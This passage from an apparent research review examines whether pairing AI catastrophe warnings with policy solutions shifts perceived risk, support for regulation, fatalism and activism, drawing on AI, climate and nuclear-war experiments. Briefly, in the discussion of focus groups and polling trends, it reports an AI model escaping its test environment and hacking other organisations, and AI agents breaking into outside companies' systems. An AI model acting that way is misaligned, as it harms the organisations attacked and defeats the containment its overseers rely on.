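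The mixed article changed the tone along with the content, and a reader who felt better at the end may have been responding to the optimism rather than the policy proposal. Roniger had no arm that offered hope without a policy proposal, so her results can't separate the two effects.

The mixed article also combined the other two rather than adding a passage to the fear article. If Roniger kept the articles to a similar length, readers of the mixed article saw less about the danger than readers of the fear article did, and that alone could have lowered the risk they perceived.

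The hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce the risk, and an effort already under way differs from a law that Congress has yet to pass. A reader who learns that engineers are making progress on keeping AI systems under control could reasonably conclude that the danger is smaller than she thought and that new laws are less urgent. An article proposing a testing law gives her no reason to conclude either, because the law does nothing until it is enacted. The gap in perceived risk between the fear and mixed articles may therefore overstate how much a policy proposal would lower perceived risk.

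Finally, each group read only one article, so a dull opening or an especially clear explanation of misalignment in the mixed article would also have affected the results.

The study also leaves out fatalism and political efficacy, since participants said only how effective regulation would be.

### Roniger's cautions and her readers' questions

The experiment was Roniger's first study of this kind. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had trouble choosing a statistical analysis, and she asks readers to interpret the results with some caution.

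The number of tests is a concern. Her summary describes ten outcomes: six measures of perceived risk, two policy questions and two intentions. Four groups can be paired in six ways, giving 60 possible comparisons. If the articles had no effect, about three comparisons would still be significant at the 5 percent level. The findings on existential risk are fairly safe from this problem, because the same ordering appeared on every measure and the change at the ends of the scale was large. The effects on intentions are more likely to be false positives.

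When Roniger posted her summary online, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of AI risk, asked whether some property of the articles other than emotion could have caused the differences. Roniger replied that the articles certainly differed in other ways, and that this was why she had asked participants about their emotions. Their answers help show whether the articles produced the intended feelings, but can't rule out other causes, because neither the feelings people reported nor their beliefs about regulation were randomly assigned.

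The same reader asked what organisations like his should do differently. Roniger said she found it hard to give solid recommendations from this study alone. She mostly advised communicators to be clear about their aims. Someone who wants to raise concern as much as possible should write a different article from someone who wants to build support for an agency.

For future research, she suggested measuring people's views both before and after they read, and studying Republicans more closely, because they saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. Another reader wondered whether support for regulation could be broken down further or was mostly general. Roniger asked about only one kind of regulation, so it's impossible to tell from her data, which she offered to share. The easiest next step would be for someone to use the data to estimate the difference between the mixed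 and fear articles on every outcome, with confidence intervals.

### No direct replication, and few close relatives

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Roniger's experiment as of October 2026. No published experiment seems to have randomly added one named policy to a warning about AI catastrophe either, though several studies come close in some respects.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a short experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of added safeguards. AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, or could feel things. They read a description of the project with safeguards, without safeguards or with no mention of them, and said how strongly they supported it. Differences between the descriptions accounted for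 about 12 percent of the variation in support, after allowing for the gap between AI researchers and the public. This is a large effect for a survey experiment.

So people can care a great deal about whether safeguards are in place. But the experiment concerned the possible feelings of an AI system rather than a catastrophe, and it measured support for the project rather than for a law. Support for the project could easily rise while support for a law falls, because a person who hears that a company has good safeguards may become happier with the company and see less need to regulate it.

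Roniger's result on the pause has better support. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments in which Americans who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections became significantly more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use, and to put safety ahead of innovation in regulation. In the control group, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a ban. Political deception is a very different harm from extinction, but this is another case in which describing a danger was enough to raise support for a drastic policy.

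Other experiments vary the danger without offering solutions. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments, with more than 10,000 participants in total, in which people read headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. Respondents were generally more concerned about immediate risks than about a future in which AI threatens humanity. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested stories about AI harms on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story raised concern, and stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories built on statistics. The researchers used a mediation analysis to attribute the difference to vividness, but that explanation has the same weakness as Roniger's, because they randomised the type of victim and only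 measured how vivid people found the story.

Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read one of several texts about AI safety. They rated an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell most favourably, but their concern about AI risk rose only slightly, and the data were too weak to show that the readings had any effect.

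Several studies without a randomized control group report bigger changes. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, gave all participants the same material and questioned them before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, if advanced AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who already knew more about the subject changed their minds less. An audience that chose to attend a talk on AI extinction, and whose median estimate was already 50 percent, is very different from Roniger's control group, in which only 2 percent gave the risk the top score. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that short explainers raised concern and support for regulation, but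 in a pilot of only 100 people.

A replication today might also get different results, because Americans now have more reason to find a frightening article credible. In its July 2026 focus groups, Engagious used warnings from the heads of AI companies to argue that catastrophic risks deserved concern. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, it replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. Participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, then found the future dangers much more plausible.

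The July and August groups contained different people, and the script changed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But low credibility was the main limit on the effect of Roniger's fear article. If an article written now could cite a real incident, it might raise perceived risk more than hers did, and a hopeful article might lose some of its advantage in credibility.

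## Whether a solution raises support for regulation

A solution has to add to the effect of the warning alone. In the Oxford experiment, the risk-only article increased readers' support for a federal agency, and the hopeful article did not clearly increase it more. It therefore helps to know how much a threat-only message usually changes opinion. Researchers have measured its effect on perceived threat fairly well, but its effect on support for regulation much less well.

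### What warnings achieve without a solution

The largest body of data comes from the three Zurich experiments mentioned earlier, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in full in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in the three message groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

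The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The June participants also answered on a ten-point scale, where ratings rose by 0.31, about half as much relative to the length of the scale. This rise was no longer significant after a statistical adjustment. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. They found no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe made people less concerned about present harms.

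Hoes and Gilardi also measured policy support. They asked some participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, and in the May experiment they asked about AI governance. The main text of their article doesn't report the answers because it deals with a different dispute. But the data are public, and the first two experiments each had about 750 people per group, so anyone could use them to work out whether catastrophe headlines alone raise support for governing AI.

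Another American experiment, from May 2024, does report a result for regulation. Participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's dangers, a matching one on its benefits, or, in the control group, only a one-sentence definition of AI. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how important it is for the federal government to regulate AI's development. Ratings were 0.21 points higher after the article on dangers than in the control group (*p* = 0.008). The article on benefits did not lower ratings.

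With groups of 877 and 1,330 people, that *p*-value implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the effect is about 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people answering yes to a yes-or-no question from 70 percent to about 74 percent.

The article mostly described everyday dangers, such as serious errors, surveillance and students who never learn to write, so a catastrophe warning might work better or worse. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a filter that couldn't apply to control participants, who had no article to read. The two article groups therefore kept only the more patient readers, who may think differently about regulation.

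The same article lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points, about three times its effect on support for regulation. A ceiling effect could explain the difference if most of the control group already rated regulation as important. The published text gives identical figures for the question about developing AI further and a question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one set may be a copying error.

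Length also seems to matter. In a 2021 experiment, Bingaman and colleagues found little difference between showing people no message and showing them a one-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity." Fifty-five percent of those who read the warning supported AI's development, compared with 58 percent of those who did not. The testing law in the invented warning also gets only one sentence.

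The earlier 2023 study of American and Dutch audiences found larger changes in perceived threat. It consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each, who read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from asking people a second time about a subject they had just read about.

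A second measure in that study counted the participants who moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it to the list, but treated a fall as no effect. People who simply answered a little differently the second time could therefore only make the material look effective. The study reports wide support for government involvement among participants whose awareness had risen, but not how many of them had favoured it beforehand, so it can't show that the material raised support.

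### Asking readers whether they changed their minds

*Effective AI Outreach* reports much more dramatic figures on support for regulation. Noah Wilson, who ran the pilot, gave each of 100 people one of four short readings about AI risk. They spent an average of three minutes on the reading and the questions combined. Afterward, 81 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation, and 79 percent said they were more concerned. These figures are very weak evidence of how much the readings changed anyone's mind.

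Wilson asked people whether the reading had affected their views, with five possible answers: less supportive, no change, and slightly, moderately or much more supportive. These were scored from −1 to 3, so people who skipped the reading and clicked at random would pick one of the three "more" answers 60 percent of the time and average 1.0. The actual averages were 1.70 for regulation and 1.50 for concern. Probably few people clicked at random, but careless answers would tend to be counted as persuasion.

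Even careful participants may misreport how much their opinion changed, because they have to compare it with the one they held a few minutes earlier and never wrote down. Someone who has wanted AI regulation for years and enjoyed the article may well answer "much more supportive" because that is the closest option to "I agree." Twenty of the 100 participants were also Wilson's friends and family, who had a reason to give encouraging answers.

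A control group would show how much of the reported increase in support the readings caused. Suppose another 100 people had read about how factories make computer chips, and 50 percent of them then said they had become more supportive of regulating AI. The original readings would then account for 31 percentage points, not 81. A simpler method is to compare what each group thinks now instead of asking people whether their views changed.

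### How much room is left for support to rise

By autumn 2026, Americans already favoured most of the AI regulation that pollsters described to them, without having read any experimental message. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 91 percent of adults said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74 percent said it was very important. Eighty-six percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed.

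Other pollsters found majorities too, though not always such large ones. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In the same poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. A Harris survey for Harvard found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less.

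How close support is to its ceiling depends on the question and on who is answering. Almost nobody objects to "guardrails," a word that commits the respondent to nothing, while "more regulation" puts off some people who would accept a safety standard. A Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 5 October, reported in Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, found that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans support stricter regulation. A message therefore has about twice as much room to raise support among Republicans as among Democrats.

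The table below shows how the ceiling affects an experiment. It assumes that opinions follow a bell curve and that a message moves everyone by 0.12 standard deviations, the effect of the article on dangers. The last column gives the number of people needed in each of two arms for 80 percent power. The figure for urgency comes from a May 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

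| Question | Agree already | Agree after the message | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails are important (Quinnipiac) | 91% | 92.8% | 3,600 |
| Require safety standards even if AI slows (Quinnipiac) | 86% | 88.5% | 2,800 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator) | 66% | 70.3% | 1,850 |
| Regulation is extremely urgent (Fox News) | 40% | 44.7% | 1,750 |
| Stop development until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac) | 30% | 34.3% | 1,850 |

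The message is equally persuasive in every row, but a researcher who asked about guardrails would see a rise of less than two points. They would need about twice as many people to detect it and might conclude that the message had failed.

### Intensity, priority and cost

The easiest way to leave room for measured support to rise is to ask how strongly people feel. In the Fox News poll, 77 percent of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, which leaves little room for an increase. Counting only the 40 percent who said "extremely urgent" would leave more. A rating scale with many points also works, provided that most people don't choose the top of it.

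The priority voters give to AI regulation is harder to move than their support for it, and politically more important. Legislators have limited time, and a voter who favours an AI law but cares more about ten other subjects gives them little reason to spend it on AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. But after the midterm elections of November 2026, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was "the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked voters what had driven their vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports the remark and Buchanan's finding that the respondents put AI companies and data centres among the industries they most wanted Democrats to crack down on.

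The one percent figure may understate how much voters care, because a question about the main reason for a vote leaves out second and third reasons. Voters did act on AI when a ballot put the matter directly to them. Mills also reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities. These disputes were as much about electricity, water and neighbourhoods as about AI, but they show that an issue can rank at the bottom of a national list and still draw a large majority when it is put to a vote.

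A researcher could measure priority by asking people to rank AI safety among a dozen issues, or to choose between two candidates who differ on AI and on another issue that matters to voters, such as taxes. Presenting a solution might raise AI's priority in a way that a question about agreement wouldn't measure. People may leave AI off their list of priorities because they can't picture what a politician would do about it, and a proposed testing law gives them a concrete example.

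The third possibility is to ask what people would give up. The Quinnipiac question about safety standards included the words "even if it slows down AI development," and 86 percent still agreed. But the 64 percent of adults who think AI is developing too fast presumably see a slowdown as a benefit. A better question would name a consequence people dislike, such as higher prices, a two-year wait for a new medical tool, or China taking the lead. The last of these would force a real choice, because nearly half of Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important to compete with China.

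Questions about policies that require sacrifice may also show more of fear's effect. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening article had its clearest advantage in support for the pause, which requires a bigger sacrifice than an agency does. If that is a general pattern, an experiment that measures support only for popular, painless regulation will miss the warning's main effect and overstate the solution's relative benefit.

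### Blue Rose Research's video tests

The largest set of experiments that includes AI warnings with solutions comes from Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm. Its slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, which includes polling up to March 2026, combines survey experiments on more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos. Blue Rose measured how much each video increased support for Democrats and then compared topics. "AI-specific populism" increased support the most.

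The example script pairs a threat with a solution. It first claims that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years and describes a future of mass unemployment and foreclosures. It then presents an "American Stability Plan," which promises guaranteed healthcare, protection from losing one's home, and a new job for anyone whose job AI takes, with income protected up to $250,000. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the plan.

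This doesn't show that adding a plan works, because Blue Rose compared AI videos with videos on other subjects, and no part of the deck compares the script with a version that lacks the plan. The script also contains a villain, a tax on the rich and a closing attack on politicians who "work for the bots," any of which might persuade a viewer. Videos on different topics also differ in who made them and how well, so the comparison between topics is correlational even if Blue Rose randomly assigned people to each video. The slide includes no average effect or margin of error.

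The outcome, a shift towards the Democrats, is also the wrong measure of support for regulation. A viewer could warm to the party because it promises healthcare, without forming an opinion about how the government should regulate AI. A Republican might like all three promises and still not move towards the party.

The plan also differs from a testing law in that it compensates people who lose their jobs to AI rather than reducing the number of jobs lost. Each viewer can therefore imagine benefiting personally, which makes the plan more like a tetanus shot than a limit on computing power. No equivalent exists for extinction, because nobody could compensate the victims. So even a large effect for this script would be weak grounds for expecting one from a warning about catastrophe that ends by proposing a treaty.

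Blue Rose could answer the question cheaply because it already has the videos and a system for testing them. It could replace the three promises in the script with filler of the same length, show each version to a few thousand people, and then ask them about AI policy as well as about the party.

### How well ITIF's criticism holds up

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *Polling as Propaganda*, a hostile review of the deck. It accuses Blue Rose of false choices, leading questions, selective presentation and testing a false claim. Blue Rose printed the wording of its questions, so readers can check most of these charges, some of which are much stronger than others.

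The criticism about false choices is largely fair. Blue Rose asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting" tech companies' profits, and encouraging innovation, even if companies profit while eliminating American jobs. Fifty-eight percent chose the workers, 20 percent chose innovation and 22 percent were not sure. Respondents who wanted both could not say so. The options also combined several issues, including healthcare and competition with other countries, so the result doesn't show 58 percent support for any particular policy.

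The ranking is probably right, however. The AP-NORC poll let people rate each goal separately instead of choosing between them, and about eight in ten called protecting workers highly important, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. ITIF goes too far in saying the Blue Rose result reveals nothing about what people want from AI policy.

ITIF also says that Blue Rose introduced the idea of a "rigged" economy as an established fact and then treated the 64 percent who agreed with it as confirmation. The survey was not circular in this way. The deck opens by describing the economy as rigged, but that text is for the deck's readers. Respondents chose between two options, that things are rigged for the elite or that things are mostly fair. They answered in December 2025, while the questions about workers and tech profits come from a separate survey in March. The deck does not show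 the question order, so an earlier question in either survey could have primed people.

Two questions that ITIF does not mention are better evidence for its suspicion. Blue Rose found that 52 percent of people were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, and 56 percent were concerned that this would happen because of AI. Losing a job because of AI can't be more likely than losing a job for any reason. The simplest explanation is that naming AI in a question makes people report more worry, which is a good reason to be careful with every figure of this kind.

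The complaint about selective presentation is weak. ITIF says Blue Rose buried its most balanced finding, that 44 percent of Americans are optimistic about AI's development and 41 percent are pessimistic, and led with the 69 percent who think an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both figures are on the same slide, and the balanced one is broken down by sex, age and race. ITIF omits another result on that slide, that pessimists outnumber optimists by 39 percent to 18 percent on AI's long-term effect on society.

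ITIF's best criticism is of the script's claim that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. The script gives no source for this, and ITIF says that mainstream economic research produces nothing close to it. Researchers can still accurately measure a false claim's effect on people, so the claim doesn't invalidate the experiment, but it does limit what an honest campaigner can learn. A script with a defensible number might frighten people less, and the plan might then seem out of proportion to the problem. Blue Rose gives no separate result for this script, so readers can't compare the effect of the exaggeration with the effect of the plan.

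### Climate experiments that measured policy support

Climate researchers have studied hopeful and practical messages for longer, and several have measured how these messages affect support for policy. In 2018, Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart published an experiment in which a national sample of Americans saw news texts and photographs about either the causes and effects of climate change or the actions that could address it. The texts about action made people more hopeful, less afraid and less angry.

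Hope and fear were each associated with more support for climate policies, particularly among conservatives. A text about action made people more hopeful but less afraid, so it would have raised support through hope and lowered it through fear. Roniger's mixed article may have had the same effect. Feldman and Hart did not assign the emotions at random, so their analysis has the same weakness as Roniger's.

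In 2016, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested a suggestion advocates often make, that people would like climate policy better if they heard about benefits other than a safer climate, such as new technology and green jobs, better health or stronger communities. They compared these justifications with the usual one in two survey experiments with 1,675 people in total, and concluded that simple reframing was unlikely to raise public support.

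This null result isn't decisive. If each experiment split its participants evenly among four justifications, each group had about 210 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations. The experiments would usually have missed an effect the size of the one in the May 2024 AI experiment. They also didn't test adding a solution, because everyone heard about climate policy and only the reason for it changed. The result does suggest that a campaigner won't gain much by praising the side benefits of a testing law, such as jobs for inspectors.

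A much larger experiment puts a tighter limit on what short messages can do. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and an international team published a test of eleven climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points, that is an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Another intervention described successful collective action, including the recovery of the ozone layer. It was about the closest of the eleven to an efficacy statement, and it did not raise support more than the letter did.

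Those figures fit the modest results of the climate protest trial and Voelkel's replications. Experiments that measure behavior rather than support are a separate matter.

### How large an effect to expect for AI

No experiment has directly tested how much a solution adds to the effect of an AI warning, so any figure is a guess, but the evidence puts some limits on it. An entire article about AI's dangers raised support for regulation by about 0.12 standard deviations. In health research, fear appeals with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of those without one. If a solution also doubled the effect of an AI warning, it would add another 0.12 standard deviations. This is a generous assumption, because it is easier to convince people that a vaccine will work than that action by Congress will.

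An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would raise support on Navigator's question about wanting more regulation from 66 to about 70 percent, but a rise of one to three points is more likely. On Quinnipiac's question about safety standards, where 86 percent already agree, the likely rise is one or two points. An experiment would need about 6,300 people in each of its two arms to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which is in the lower part of the likely range.

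According to Navigator Research, the share of Americans who want more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. During those months, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems and the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of voters who think AI could get out of control and endanger humankind was about the same as in August 2025. It would be surprising if one added sentence moved support for regulation by five points if ten months of such news moved it by only six.

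Adding a policy solution to a warning should raise support for that policy more than support for regulation in general. Most people already have a view on whether the government should regulate AI, but few have one on whether it should license training runs above a certain size. A message that explains such a policy gives them information as well as encouragement, though how much this helps must depend on the policy.

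Fear probably does more than a solution to make people accept the drawbacks of regulation or give AI higher priority. This prediction rests on thin evidence, mainly the Oxford result on the pause. A two-by-two experiment could test it by asking each person three questions: whether she supports a testing law, whether she would still support it if it delayed a medical tool she wanted, and where AI ranks among the issues that decide her vote. If the solution raised only support for the law, a campaigner would gain agreement but no extra pressure on Congress to pass it.

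## Whether a solution reduces fatalism and leads people to act

People can support a policy without pressing anyone to adopt it. In the early 1980s, 77 percent of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that most people did nothing beyond voicing that support. They didn't write to their representatives, join or fund antinuclear groups, or sign petitions, even though they pictured nuclear war as total destruction and didn't expect to survive one.

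Fiske notes that most people rarely do anything political beyond voting, and that there was no evidence they expected their actions to have consequences. The freeze was a simple policy with a name, so naming a solution is clearly not enough to make people act, though it might still help by making them less fatalistic. A limited search found no AI experiment that compared fatalism or hopelessness after warnings with and without a solution, so the most relevant evidence comes from messages about climate change and nuclear war, and from a large experiment on AI and jobs.

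### How to measure fatalism

The invented survey items below separate beliefs that a general question about whether anything can be done would mix together.

| Belief | Item (agree or disagree) | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot be stopped | "Someone will build AI that humans cannot control, whatever laws governments pass." | A named policy and a reason to expect it to work |
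| Government will not stop it | "Congress will not pass a strict AI safety law, however many voters want one." | Evidence that the policy can be won |
| I don't know how to help | "I would not know how to contact my representative about AI." | Instructions |
| My help would make no difference | "Nothing I do by myself will affect what Congress does about AI." | Evidence that individual efforts add up |

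Someone who says "I can do nothing" could mean either of the last two. She may know how to email a senator but think it a waste of time, in which case instructions won't change her mind.

Naming a policy mainly addresses the belief that AI cannot be stopped, since some people who believe this have probably never heard of a way to stop it. To change the belief that government will not act, the writer would need evidence that the law can pass, such as a similar law already passed by a state or a past case in which legislators overruled a powerful industry.

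The items are about AI because general questions about politics predict action less well. Schatz (1991), in *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism*, studied activism on nuclear war, the environment and his university's finances. People's belief that they could influence government on the specific issue generally predicted their activism better than their belief that they could influence government overall. Their confidence in their own influence was also generally a better predictor than their belief that somebody could have influence.

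Respondents don't always make these distinctions. In a study that Schatz cites, a scale about what a person can achieve individually had a correlation of 0.77 with one about what citizens can achieve together. Schatz suggests that people who say they can have an impact may be picturing themselves as part of a group, which is why the last item in the table includes the words "by myself."

Fatalism is also different from pessimism. A researcher could separate them by asking people how likely an AI catastrophe is if governments do nothing, and how likely it is if every major government adopts strict limits. Someone who answers 70 percent to the first question and 20 percent to the second is very worried but not fatalistic, while someone who answers 70 percent to both thinks the limits would be useless.

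The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked about the risk only under unimpeded development, so it can't show whether the audience became more fatalistic as its estimates of the risk rose. After the talk, people agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority. This is some evidence against fatalism, but it isn't conclusive, because a person can want something to be a priority and still expect nobody to deal with it.

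A survey that measured only fear and sadness would miss some fatalists. Fiske describes a group of "altruistic fatalists," who considered nuclear war quite possible and impossible to prevent but reported little anxiety.

### A climate warning with and without a named plan

One climate experiment comes fairly close to adding a policy to a warning. Feldman and Hart (2015), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, randomly assigned 425 Americans to read one of four news articles. The control article described only the expected harm from climate change. The other three opened with a proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut carbon pollution from existing power plants by 30 percent by 2030, and ended with the same description of harm.

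Each article about the proposal also had a paragraph on one kind of efficacy. Political scientists divide political efficacy into *internal efficacy*, the belief that one can take part in politics, and *external efficacy*, the belief that government responds. The internal version said that people were finding it easy to comment on the proposal. In the external version, an analyst praised the EPA's willingness to listen to such comments. The response efficacy version said that the proposal would slow warming and might lead China and India to set stronger limits.

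All three versions of the article made readers more hopeful. On a seven-point scale, hope averaged 3.23 after the control article, 3.81 after the internal version, 3.99 after the external version and 4.24 after the response efficacy version. The response efficacy version's increase over the control was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a single article. But no group read about the proposal without an efficacy paragraph, so much of the increase may have come from learning that a plan existed. The control article was also a third as long as the others.

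Feldman and Hart then asked people how likely they were to contact officials, protest, sign a petition, volunteer or donate over the next 12 months. The articles had no detectable overall effect on these intentions. With about 106 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.38 standard deviations or larger, so it would probably have missed a modest effect.

Opposing changes in hope and fear may also have hidden an effect, as in the same researchers' 2018 experiment, because both emotions predicted stronger intentions to act. The table shows Feldman and Hart's estimates of how much the response efficacy article changed intentions through each emotion, in points on a seven-point scale.

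| Readers | Through hope | Through fear |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | +0.39 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Moderates | +0.29 | −0.22 |
| Conservatives | +0.33 | +0.21 |

Among moderates, the loss of fear cancelled about three-quarters of the gain from hope. Conservatives seem to have become more afraid after reading that the plan would work, perhaps because a problem is easier to take seriously when it has a solution. But only about 33 conservatives read each article, and the rise in their fear was not quite statistically significant.

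These estimates come from a mediation analysis, so they have the same weakness as Roniger's. Feldman and Hart's measure of hope also included feeling "enthusiastic," and readers who felt enthusiastic about regulating power plants were probably more inclined to sign a petition before reading anything.

The articles didn't detectably change anger. Angrier readers were more likely to ask for a link to the EPA's comment page, but no more likely to plan activism. A much larger study, *Climate Communications Evoking both Negative and Positive Emotions Drive Advocacy*, tested 17 climate messages on 31,324 Americans and found that anger, guilt, sadness and hope all encouraged public, political and financial advocacy. If AI warnings work the same way, a solution that calms readers could reduce both their fatalism and their urge to act.

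### Which beliefs a news story can change

In a second experiment, reported in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (2016), Hart and Feldman measured the efficacy beliefs themselves. They divided 1,426 Americans into seven groups of about 200. One group read nothing. The others read a story about the effects of climate change that included either encouraging or discouraging information about one kind of efficacy. In each of these groups, half read about a carbon tax and half about investment in renewable energy.

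The table shows average agreement with each belief, on a scale from 1 to 7, after participants read a story about that belief. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that read nothing.

| Belief | No story | Encouraging story | Discouraging story |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am able to take part (internal) | 4.51 | 4.87* | 4.37 |
| Government responds (external) | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.02* |
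| The policies would work (response) | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.54 |

People who read no story were already fairly confident that laws against fossil fuels would work. Belief in government was the only belief that averaged below the scale's midpoint of 4. A story about a responsive government did not raise it, but a story about an unresponsive government lowered it. Readers may not have believed the story about a responsive government. A specific case of voters getting what they asked for might have convinced them more than a general assurance.

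The bottom row matters most for a warning that ends with a sentence about a testing law, because that sentence also tells readers that a policy would work. In the climate experiment, telling readers this raised response efficacy by only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. AI policies are less familiar, so people's opinions of them may be easier to change.

All three beliefs predicted stronger intentions to take political action. If we add up the direct and indirect effects in Hart and Feldman's regressions, the encouraging story about taking part raised intentions by about 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, compared with reading nothing. The encouraging story about policies raised them by about 0.05. The difference could be due to chance in groups of this size, but it fits the 1965 tetanus experiment, in which a plan for getting the shot led more people to get one. In one sentence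 of their discussion, Hart and Feldman credit the indirect effect to the story about policies, but in their results it came from the story about taking part.

By the same calculation, the three discouraging stories did not reduce intentions either. Intentions were slightly higher after each story than after reading nothing, by 0.11 to 0.15 points. This is mild evidence that gloomy messages don't make people more likely to give up than no message does.

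### Efficacy in messages about nuclear war

Like an AI catastrophe, nuclear war is a threat that no individual can remove. In the 1980s, Wolf and colleagues studied responses to nuclear war using *protection motivation theory*, which, like Witte's model, predicts that people act when perceived threat and efficacy are both high. According to Fiske, they found that people who thought nuclear war was likely and would be severe were more inclined to join antinuclear activity, as were people who felt politically capable and believed that political action works. These links between beliefs and intentions don't show that a message can create the beliefs. Activism may also strengthen the beliefs, since campaigners spend time with people who think campaigning works.

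Antinuclear activists believed that nuclear war was preventable but not survivable, while survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed the opposite. Fatalism about prevention can therefore lead people to protect themselves rather than do nothing. A person who thinks nobody will stop AI may retrain or save more money, and he would count as engaged if researchers asked only whether he had "done anything about AI."

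*The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, aired in November 1983 and was in effect a threat-only message to a national audience. Fiske describes dozens of studies of its effects. For a few weeks, people thought more about nuclear war and felt more hopeless about it. This was true even of people who hadn't watched, which suggests the publicity was partly responsible. People's policy preferences didn't change, and Congress didn't receive a flood of letters. Fiske also reports no effect on political efficacy, although not every research team agreed.

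Some people contacted antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. The frightening article in the Oxford experiment also slightly strengthened people's intentions to read and talk about the risk. A warning alone may make people curious without making them politically active.

McClenney ran an experiment on activism for nuclear arms control. Participants received a frightening message, a message meant to make them feel effective, or information alone. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men in the other two groups, while women who received it were more likely to act. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, appears to report the same experiment and gives the same pattern. McClenney attributes the pattern to a "macho" response to fear that men learn while growing up.

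Opposite effects on men and women could cancel out and leave an average near zero, but results for subgroups often fail to replicate. No participant seems to have received both the fear and efficacy treatments, so the experiment can't show whether a sense of efficacy would have kept the frightened men from withdrawing.

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, argue that people fail to act because they expect the same outcome whether they act or not. In their view, teaching people about the threat is unlikely to work without also giving them a sense of personal efficacy. But people may be right that their own action won't change the outcome, whether the goal is an arms treaty or an AI treaty. An honest campaigner can explain how many letters together can have an effect, but can't promise that any one of them will matter much.

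### Petitions about AI and jobs

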